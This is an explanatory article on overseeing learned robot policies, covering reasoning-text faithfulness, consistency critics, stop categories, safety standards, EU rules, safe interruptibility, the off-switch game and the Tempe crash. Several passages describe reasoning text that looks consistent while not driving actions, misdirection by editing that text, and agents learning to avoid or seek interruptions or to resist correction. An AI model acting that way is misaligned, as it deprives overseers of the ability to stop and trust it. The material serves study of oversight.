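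The influence of the reasoning text depends on both the task and the model. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene determines more of what to do, wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another policy, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction named different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning in 94% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

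Given a correct instruction but wrong reasoning, DeepThinkVLA still succeeded in about three out of four attempts. A supervisor who stopped it whenever the text named the wrong object would usually have stopped a robot that was about to succeed. Real misreadings may be more dangerous than this figure suggests, because most of the substituted names referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the arm had nothing to go to. Text that wrongly names an object on the table, such as a wine glass, might have more effect.

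If the text influences the action, a person can redirect the robot by editing it. According to Trinh and colleagues, Zawalski's team rewrote the reasoning once per attempt using human feedback, which raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. This also creates a security risk, because anyone else who can alter the text can misdirect the robot. Trinh and colleagues point out that safeguards such as command confirmation examine the instruction but not the reasoning.

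### Checking candidate actions against the text

Other policies write a correct plan but fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their policy's text was correct every time on tasks from its training, and that most failures came from the actions. On one task, the text correctly said that the next step was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. The paper defines the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of "faithfulness" because it includes a clumsy grasp as well as text that has no influence on the actions.

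Their method closes the gap while the robot is running, without retraining the policy:

1. The policy writes its overall plan, what it has finished, and the next step.
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of actions for that step. They differ because the policy samples its actions with some randomness.
3. A simulator plays each sequence forward and produces an image of the result.
4. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that can read images, compares the result with the written step and answers whether the step succeeded.
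5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

On familiar simulated tasks, the method succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts. On new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting two objects in a basket when no instruction had mentioned those objects together, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. When the background and camera position changed, its success rate was only 45%, though this was over 17% better than the next best method.

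Such a check depends on both the policy and the checker. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate achieves the written step, *s* the chance that the checker passes a good candidate, and *f* the chance that it passes a bad one. If the candidates are independent, the share of passed candidates that are good is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, this share is 80%, compared with 30% if the robot took the first candidate without checking. If *f* rises to 0.3, the share falls to 58%. If none of the candidates is good, the check can at best reject them all. Wu and colleagues note both limits, and report that models like GPT-4o make mistakes about fine contact between gripper and object, or when something blocks the view.

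The check also doesn't test whether the written step is correct. If the policy has mistaken the wine glass for the cup and written "grasp the object on the left", the check will select the sequence that grasps the glass most reliably. It can also miss side effects, because GPT-4o judges whether the step succeeded from only the first image, the predicted last image and the written step. An arm that puts the cup in the sink but knocks over the glass on the way might pass.

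### Scoring every link from scene to path

Foutter and colleagues look for mismatches earlier in the chain. They study driving models that write a description of the scene, a reason for the next manoeuvre and a short decision such as "yield", and then output the points the car should pass through. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from Nvidia, on 200 scenes. One had learned by imitation, and the other had received further training that rewarded accurate paths. With the further training, the path often improved even where the text was no better or didn't match the scene.

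They then trained a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller vision-language model that judges five links:

- whether the description matches the scene
- whether the reason fits the description
- whether the decision fits the reason
- whether the path fits the decision
- whether the path fits the reason

The last check catches a path that fits a vague decision but not the reason given for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the critic's training labels, which matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on new examples was 87%, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

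During training, the driving model earns a reward for staying close to an expert's path and for satisfying the critic. Leaving out a further term for correct formatting, the reward is

$$-\text{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v}\,\log c(u,v)$$

ADE is the average distance between the model's path and the expert's, *c(u, v)* is the critic's probability that two linked parts are consistent, and λ sets the weight of each link. Because of the logarithm, clear contradictions get the largest penalties. A link with a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3.

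The model trained on scenes from the United States, and Foutter and colleagues tested it on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Training after imitation | All five links consistent | Path fits the reason | Path error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Reward for the path only | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Reward for the path and from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio made the path much more consistent with the written reason, but the two still didn't match in 29% of cases, and path error rose by about 4%. Gemini rated the consistency, and the critic also learned from Gemini, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini rates as consistent.

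Foutter and colleagues report a 1.6-fold gain in responsiveness to rare events. They had Gemini add hazards such as a fire, an oncoming car or a falling cyclist to 66 ordinary driving scenes, then counted how often a model's text recognised the hazard, its path responded to it, and the two matched. The model trained with Pinocchio did all three in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo in 4.6%, or about five scenes against three. A difference of two scenes is very weak evidence, and both models failed in more than nine scenes out of ten. The paper describes the figures as a directional signal because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

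In one failure, when a cyclist appeared in the road, the model trained only on path accuracy generated text saying it should slow down, but planned to speed up. Alpamayo generated text saying it would yield, but its path steered without braking. A passenger reading either text would have had no reason to intervene.

A consistent trace can still be unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues prove that a policy that really derives its action from its text would pass a perfect version of all five checks. But a policy could also pass them by choosing its path from the image alone and separately writing a fitting description, reason and decision. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the text, as Trinh and colleagues did, and check that the path changes to match. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right", the path has to turn right.

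### Predicted images and drawn paths

Text is poor at showing exactly where a robot's hand will go. *ACoT-VLA*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, compares text with two other intermediate steps, a predicted image of the goal and a rough path. A goal image could show the owner the cup in the sink, and a path could appear as a line over the camera image.

A predicted image can show either the robot's goal or the expected result of its actions. In a system such as CoT-VLA, the policy predicts an image of its next subgoal and then chooses actions to reach it. Like a written subtask, the image is a statement of intent, and the actions may fail to achieve it. A world model can instead start from actions the policy has already chosen and predict their result, such as the wine glass tipping over.

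Wu and colleagues' check uses prediction in this second way, but its predictions came from the same kind of simulator the robot was acting in, so they were far more accurate than they would be in a real kitchen. For real robots, Wu and colleagues suggest using a learned world model or a detailed virtual copy of the scene, either of which would add its own errors.

How much a preview video helps depends on how often it shows success before a failure. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 attempts, and the world model generates a video of success before all 90 successful attempts and 4 of the failures. The owner sees 94 reassuring videos, 4 of which precede a failure, so the risk of failure after a reassuring video is about 4% instead of 10%. If the world model was trained on few examples of spills and generates a video of success before 9 of the 10 failures, the risk is still about 9%, so the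 video helps very little.

Task success rates don't measure whether a policy does what its plan says. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, Zhong and colleagues report average success of 81.1% for CoT-VLA and 98.5% for their own system, which plans with rough paths. These scores don't show how often a predicted image matched what happened. The two systems also differ in many other ways. A fairer comparison for Zhong and colleagues' system is π0.5, the VLA they built it on, which scored 96.9%.

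Their rough path would also be an imperfect preview. One part of the system proposes it, and another produces the final actions by combining it with internal features that nobody can read. The arm could therefore depart from the line on the screen. The lines in Jiang and colleagues' display don't have this problem, because they show the action chunk itself rather than a separate statement of intent.

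Paths may also be better for the robot. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares kinds of reasoning on a difficult simulated benchmark, where a policy without reasoning succeeded 19.0% of the time. Writing the next movement raised success by 4.1 percentage points, and writing a path as points in the camera image raised it by 4.8. Writing only the goal, the plan or the subtask lowered it by about one percentage point. A caption such as "putting away the cup" is the easiest part for an owner to read, but it did not improve control in this test. A path in the camera image did, and a screen can also show it.

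### Reasoning that nobody can read

The same paper argues for dropping the text once training is over, because its researchers found that small errors in written reasoning build up and spoil the action that follows. Their model, ERVLA, learns from reasoning text in some examples and from actions alone in others, then acts without writing anything. It reached 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO. A person watching it has no text to read. A developer could turn the writing back on, but the policy would then act on text that might contain the errors the design avoids.

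Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that a reasoning step written as text, such as "finish the first subtask, then the second", lasts for many action chunks and gives little guidance for the current one. Their policy instead reasons in "continuous thoughts", lists of numbers that it computes before acting and never turns into words. It uses at most two of these, each compressed to 128 numbers, for 16 actions.

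To make the numbers useful, training includes a second copy of the model that changes more slowly and has to predict the correct actions from the first model's numbers. The paper calls this verification, but the verifier is another neural network. The check shows that the numbers help produce the right action, but it gives a human supervisor no way to find out what they mean.

Compared with π0.5, the method raised average success on subtasks by 40.4% on a two-armed robot and 26.3% on a mobile one, with ten attempts at each task on the two-armed robot. It should also be much faster than generating text, because it produces two lists of numbers instead of hundreds of words or word fragments. The policy ran ten times a second on the two-armed robot, while the original embodied chain of thought needed about 5 s per step. The models and hardware differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison of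 speed.

Researchers can still observe such reasoning from outside. Wu, Matsushima and Ota plotted a robot's thoughts as points on a two-dimensional map while it did a task that involved sorting green socks. A person first threw other objects into the workspace, and the points stayed in one cluster. When the green socks arrived, the points jumped to another region, and they moved again when the robot began to put the socks down. The map shows that something relevant has changed, but the labels "pickup" and "placement" came from watching the robot. An owner who saw a point jump wouldn't know whether the arm was about to pick up the cup or the glass.

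A developer could train another network to describe the numbers in words, but that description, like written reasoning, might not reflect what determines the action.

### What sensible text tells a supervisor

A supervisor can check some of the text directly. If it places the cup where the glass stands, the policy has probably misread the scene, and pausing the robot is reasonable even though it may still succeed. Text that looks right is weaker evidence, because it often looks right before failures too. By Bayes' rule,

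$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{sensible}) = \frac{P(\text{sensible} \mid \text{failure})\,P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{sensible})}$$

On Wu and colleagues' familiar tasks, the text was correct before every success and every failure, so reading it doesn't change the estimated risk of failure. A supervisor can learn more from less reliable text. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time, and its text is sensible before 95% of successes and 60% of failures. Sensible text then lowers the risk of failure from 10% to 6.6%, while odd text raises it to 47%. With these numbers, a supervisor has good reason to look closely when the text is odd, but not to stop watching when it is sensible.

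Software can help a person monitor a robot's stated reasoning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a system that predicts from half-written reasoning whether it will turn out correct, before the policy generates any action. The system warns only about faulty reasoning, so a robot arm could still depart from correct reasoning and go wrong without a warning.

At four words a second, a person needs 38 s to read a 150-word trace, so a full trace, like a conventional planner's explanation, is better suited to approving a plan before the robot starts. While the arm is moving, the owner has time to read only a few words, such as the current subtask. These are most informative when shown beside a path computed from the policy's actions. If the words name the cup but the path ends at the glass, the owner can see that something is wrong without knowing which part of the policy failed.

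## What happens when a person presses stop?

Suppose the kitchen owner sees that the path on the screen ends at the wine glass and presses stop. The button only sends a signal, and the arm's response depends on how its designer connected that signal to the motors and brakes. In some situations, standing still is more dangerous than moving.

### Three ways to halt an arm

Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop, which IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, numbers 0, 1 and 2:

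- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. On a typical arm, springs then clamp the brakes shut, because the brakes need electricity to stay open. This works even if the control software has crashed, but nothing steers the arm while it slows down.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm under control, then cuts the power once the arm is at rest. It is gentler, but it relies on the controller and motors until the arm has stopped.
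- A category 2 stop also slows the arm under control but leaves the power on, so the motors hold it in place. The robot can resume quickly. A fault could also set it moving again, so a separate safety circuit has to watch for movement and cut the power if it detects any.

Cutting the power isn't always the fastest option, as the UR3's stopping times in the first section show.

However it brakes, the arm travels some distance after the signal. If the signal takes a time *t* to reach the brakes, and the arm then slows from speed *v* at a steady rate *a*, the stopping distance is

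$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The kitchen arm takes 0.2 s to stop from 0.5 m/s. If 0.05 s of that is signal delay, the arm slows at 3.3 m/s² and its hand travels about 6 cm before stopping. With the same delay and braking, the distance would be 2 cm at 0.25 m/s and 20 cm at 1 m/s. Doubling the speed roughly triples the distance here, because the braking part of it grows with the square of the speed. A heavy load or an outstretched arm usually increases the distance. At 0.5 m/s, the arm covers 80 cm while the owner notices, judges and presses, so better brakes would shorten the total by only a few centimetres.

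### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The categories describe how a machine halts, but safety standards also classify stops by their purpose. A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machine-safety software company IBF Solutions, summarises the functions the standard covers.

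An emergency stop ends all of the machine's hazardous functions, typically when a person presses a button. A protective stop ends the hazards that a particular safety device guards against, for example when a scanner detects someone walking toward the robot. The new edition also calls for a normal stop, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop for ordinary halts, such as at the end of a shift. A normal stop should halt the robot without accidentally releasing its load.

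| Function | Result | Default reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions end | Level c |
| Protective stop | The hazards covered by the safety device end | Level d |
| Enabling function | Protective stop | Level d |
| Reduced speed | Robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s | Level d |

These performance levels limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Level c allows fewer than three such failures per million hours of operation, and level d fewer than one. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

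By default, then, the standard requires the automatic stop to be more reliable than the button a person presses. This makes sense in a factory, where fences and sensors are supposed to prevent most accidents and the button is a backup. The kitchen owner has no fence and so has to rely more on the button.

The enabling function is the modern form of the dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the person lets go. It saves the time needed to reach for a button, but someone must hold the switch for as long as the robot moves. The speed limit of 250 mm/s is the same speed that Beauchamp considered too fast in 1989 for people working near a robot without such a switch.

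### When standing still does harm

If the arm is carrying something, the gripper matters as much as the joints. A gripper that closes with a spring keeps hold of a cup when the power goes off, but one that relies on suction may drop it. The European Union's new law on machine safety, the Machinery Regulation, requires machines that lift things to keep loads from creeping dangerously or falling unexpectedly, even if the power fails or the operator stops the machine. A designer might therefore keep the gripper powered while the emergency stop cuts power to the joints.

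A sudden stop can spill a full mug of tea even if the robot grips it firmly. When the kitchen arm brakes at 3.3 m/s², about a third of the acceleration of gravity, the surface of the tea tilts to a slope of about one in three. In a mug 8 cm across, the tea rises 1.4 cm at the front edge, so it spills if the owner filled the mug to within a centimetre of the rim. If a child is standing next to the table, a slower stop could be safer.

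Stopping can also prolong an injury. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218 distinguishes between a robot pushing a body part that can move away and clamping one that can't, and it limits force and pressure in both cases. If the arm has trapped the owner's hand against the table, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. The owner needs the arm to back off or to have joints that a person can push by hand. But an arm that backs off automatically may hit someone behind it.

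The problem is greatest for robots that balance on legs. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which reports the work of a study group at the IEEE, an engineering association, gives the average current humanoid robot as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. If a bipedal robot like this fails badly, it can fall on whatever is beneath it, including a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. A stiff pole of the same height that starts leaning by 2° leans by 20° after one second, and its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot's legs may buckle instead, but cutting its power isn't a safe way to stop it near people.

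Freezing every joint doesn't work either if the robot is in the middle of a step. In the simplest model of walking, a robot moving at speed *v* with its centre of mass at height *h* comes to rest only if it puts its foot down this far ahead of that centre:

$$x = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

At 1 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.9 m up and gravity *g* at 9.8 m/s², *x* is 30 cm. If the robot freezes before it takes this step, it falls forward.

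Most safety standards require that a stop not introduce new hazards. Prather and Keller point out that a moving humanoid may need extra movements to reach a stable position, such as shifting parts of its body to keep its balance, and that these movements can also create hazards. To stop safely, the robot might therefore take another step and kneel before switching off.

Such a stop depends on the same sensors and software that may have caused the problem. A category 0 stop works because it doesn't need the software, but a balancing robot needs its software to stay upright. Ordinary reliability ratings count dangerous failures per hour, so they don't cover a robot that slips on a wet floor while every component is working. Prather and Keller found no test methods for validating balance as a safety function. One test they propose is to topple the robot deliberately and measure its recovery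 time, the force of the impact and its final position. A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power would avoid most of these problems.

### Starting again

Releasing the emergency stop button should not by itself restart the robot. A restart interlock keeps it still until a person deliberately resets it, ideally from where they can see that nobody is within the robot's reach. ISO 10218:2025 revises the requirements for restart interlocks and resets, according to IBF Solutions.

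After a stop, a robot that runs a learned policy may still have the rest of its last action chunk in memory. If the owner has since moved the glass or pushed the arm aside, resuming that chunk would make the robot act on outdated information. The software should discard the chunk, take a new camera image, and show a new preview before the arm moves.

Even then, the robot may repeat its mistake. If the owner changes nothing, the policy receives nearly the same image and instruction as before and will probably choose the glass again. The owner has to remove the glass, give a clearer instruction, or correct the robot's record of the scene, as users can in Besch and colleagues' system.

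### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it after the 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though knowing about the bias may not prevent it. Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a "halt in a safe state".

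The last phrase matters for robots because a humanoid that has collapsed on someone has halted but isn't in a safe state. The article doesn't specify the safe state for each kind of machine, so engineers have to work it out, usually with the help of technical standards.

However, Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to most robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply, not including Article 14. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including the ones on oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates for high-risk systems don't depend on when technical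 standards become available.

People disagree about the effect of this change. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that legislators meant to reorganise manufacturers' obligations, not remove them. It adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the decision, arguing that workers could be seriously injured or killed if an AI system that protects them fails. Both points can be true, because the general safety requirements for machines still apply but nobody yet knows what the detailed rules on overseeing a robot's AI will require.

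The Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring a legible plan. According to the text reproduced by Certifico, a machine safety website, one provision covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". Designers must also avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. It is unclear whether a policy that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts as self-evolving, so the provision may not cover it.

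ISO 10218:2025 is voluntary, but in September 2026 it became a harmonised standard in the European Union. IBF Solutions explains that if a manufacturer follows it, the robot is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption rests on the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation will soon replace.

The gap in safety standards is wider for balancing robots. The British standards body BSI says that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into workplaces. The German standards body DIN lists a project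 to adopt the standard in Europe, which began in January 2026.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices; not directly to machinery |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; its added requirements for high-risk AI must apply by 2 August 2028 |
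| ISO 10218:2025 | Published in February 2025; harmonised under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Not yet a standard; a committee draft was out for consultation in June 2026 |

Neither ISO standard covers the kitchen robot, because both are for industrial settings. For robots outside industry, the ISO draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

### A stop the robot can't interfere with

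Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat interruptibility more broadly in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. The report isn't law, and most of its examples concern software. Under its principle of interruptibility, people must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

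Developers should build the stop outside the agent's reasoning, for example as an emergency button wired directly to the robot's motor power, so that no output of the policy can restore the power. A spoken "stop" that the policy receives as another instruction may fail, because instructions don't always affect what a vision-language-action (VLA) model does. A designer who wants voice control should therefore have separate software recognise the word and trigger the stop.

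Bengio and colleagues also recommend graduated intervention, from slowing an agent to shutting it off. For the kitchen arm, the mildest response might be to halve its speed, which would give the owner twice as long before it reached the glass. The arm could then pause with its motors still powered, and lose power only if it kept moving. A milder stop also makes a false alarm less disruptive, so the owner can press earlier.

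Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into units that a person can undo together. The arm could put a cup back on the table this way, but it couldn't put wine back into a broken glass. Bengio and colleagues assign the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls its surroundings, which in a kitchen means the owner.

### How interruptions can distort learning

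A robot that learns from rewards can also learn from interruptions, and may draw the wrong lesson. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors.

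Suppose sorting earns 6 points, carrying earns 10, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. If half the trips are interrupted, carrying averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions have changed the task it is learning. In other situations, a robot could learn to avoid the person with the button, or to seek interruptions if they increased its reward.

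Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, and not as something that happens in its environment. When a person interrupts, another policy takes over:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid h) + \left(1 - \theta_t I(h)\right)\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, and *I(h)* is 1 if the person calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise. θ_t is the probability that the interruption takes effect, π_stop is the behaviour during the interruption, and π is the robot's ordinary policy. Roughly, a robot is safely interruptible if its ordinary policy converges on the behaviour that would be best for the task if there were no interruptions, even as θ_t approaches 1.

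Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard algorithms estimate the value of an action from the immediate reward *r* and the value *Q* of what can follow, reduced by a discount factor γ:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation *s′*, whether or not the robot takes it. In the warehouse, without discounting, its estimate for going outside is 10 even if a person then interrupts. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, including the forced return indoors, so its estimate settles at around 5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a modified version of Sarsa is too.

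The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, so they assume that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect, though less and less often. If a person always stopped the robot at the door, it could never learn what carrying boxes is worth. Few people would accept a physical robot whose stop button occasionally does nothing, so a designer would have to give the robot the missing experience another way, such as in simulation.

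People also don't always want safe interruptibility. When the kitchen owner stops the arm from taking the wine glass, the robot should learn from the stop. Jiang and colleagues trained their policies to avoid the action chunks that operators had rejected. But the same button press can mean "that was wrong" or merely "not now", and a learning system has to distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues found that people also stop robots by mistake. If a robot treated every stop as its own error, it would learn to avoid some correct movements.

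Interruptions can bias the training data of policies that learn by imitation, even though these policies have no reward to distort. If a developer discards every interrupted attempt, the data will contain fewer examples of the tasks that people interrupt most.

### When waiting for a person is worthwhile

A capable enough robot might also have a reason to keep a person from using the stop at all. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analyse this in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know for certain. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person choose between allowing the action and switching it off. If the person knows *U* and allows only actions that are worth more than nothing, then

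$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is never worse, because the person stops the robot in the bad cases and lets it act in the good ones.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

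Real people make mistakes. If the judge errs with probability *e* in either case, the value of waiting is

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20\,e = 6 - 14e$$

This falls below zero once *e* exceeds about 0.43, and doing nothing is then better than asking the person. The value of the stop therefore depends on the person reading the plan correctly.

The two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. If the person wrongly stops a share *f* of good actions and wrongly allows a share *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth 6(1 − *f*) − 8*m*. The error rates that Sukkerd and colleagues' model implied for people judging delivery routes show how much an explanation could matter in this example:

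| Judge | Good actions stopped | Bad actions allowed | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |
| With a contrastive explanation | 11% | 25% | 3.3 |
| Without an explanation | 32% | 56% | −0.4 |
| Allows everything | 0% | 100% | −2.0 |

The error rates come from a different task, so the values are only illustrative. With these rates, running the robot with a person who can stop it but has no explanation of its plan is slightly worse than leaving it switched off.

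Whether the robot should wait also depends on its confidence. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.95, it expects 8.5 from acting at once and 9.5 − 10.5*e* from waiting, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should leave a robot uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to accept correction. But a robot that has confidently mistaken the wine glass for the cup would expect little benefit from waiting, just when the owner most needs it to wait. This is a strong argument for a stop that works whatever the robot calculates.

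The game also assumes that switching off has no penalty and always works in time. Both assumptions are reasonable if the person decides before the robot moves, but not once the arm is in motion. If every stop subtracts 5 because the arm spills what it is carrying, waiting for a person who judges every plan correctly is worth 4 instead of 6. If stops have no penalty but half of the necessary ones come too late to prevent the harm, the value falls to 2.

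## How well do people notice a robot's error while watching?

A stop button is useful only if somebody notices a reason to press it. The time budget for the kitchen arm allowed 0.7 s for the owner to notice, which assumes the owner is already looking at it. Someone who has supervised the arm for hours may be thinking about something else or looking at a phone.

### Why watching is hard

People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem because the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators missed signs of submarines on long patrols during the Second World War. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step each second, and press a key when it took a double step, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. In results published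 in 1948, they missed roughly one double step in six during the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and about one in four after that.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this to automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person has to monitor the machine, which people do badly, and take over in emergencies, which requires skills they no longer practise. The emergencies also tend to be harder than the old job, because the machine handles the easy cases.

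If the kitchen owner fails to stop the arm on its way to the wine glass, the cause could be any of these:

- Inattention: the owner's eyes or thoughts are elsewhere. The vigilance decrement can cause this, and so can a phone.
- Automation bias: the owner sees the path end at the glass but assumes the robot must have a reason.
- Loss of practice: the owner recognises the mistake but hasn't used the stop button for months and fumbles for it.

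The remedy depends on why the owner misses an error. A loud warning may regain the attention of an owner who has looked away, but it does little for one who has seen the path and trusts it. Regular drills would help an owner who is out of practice.

### One dangerous error in 500 hours

If a robot makes one dangerous error in every 500 hours of operation, someone who supervises it for 40 hours a week will see one about every 12.5 weeks. Real failures can be almost this rare. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* cites three museum robots that averaged 72 to 216 hours between failures, or one every two to five working weeks.

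Rarity changes what a sensible person does, even one who never gets bored. If the robot makes one movement every 10 s, it makes 180,000 movements in 500 hours. Imagine an excellent supervisor who would stop 90% of dangerous movements and only one harmless movement in a thousand. That supervisor would still make about 180 needless stops for each dangerous error. Most people would start to demand stronger evidence before pressing the button, and decision theory gives the amount. Pressing stop is worthwhile only if

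$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no error})} > \frac{P(\text{no error})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a needless stop}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

If a missed error is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the supervisor should stop the robot only on evidence that is at least 180 times more likely when the robot is making an error than when it isn't. If one movement in four were an error, the slightest hint would be enough. So when errors are rare, it can be reasonable to wait until the arm's mistake is obvious, but the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

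People also monitor reliable machines less closely, a tendency known as automation complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites earlier research in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed. The Board concludes that the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure.

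Rare errors are also hard to study. If a robot makes one error every 500 hours, observing 30 errors would take 15,000 hours of supervision, or more than seven years of one person's full-time work. Experimenters instead introduce frequent errors on purpose, so their results probably overstate how well people would notice errors in a long and uneventful job.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running an experimental self-driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

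| Time before impact | The software's interpretation | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | An unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | A bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car can steer around | Looking down |
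| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path, with a collision imminent | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Collision still imminent; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 s | | Starts to steer |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

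When the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. The car travelled about 19 m during that second. By the end of it, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the software wasn't designed to brake hard just to soften an impact it couldn't avoid.

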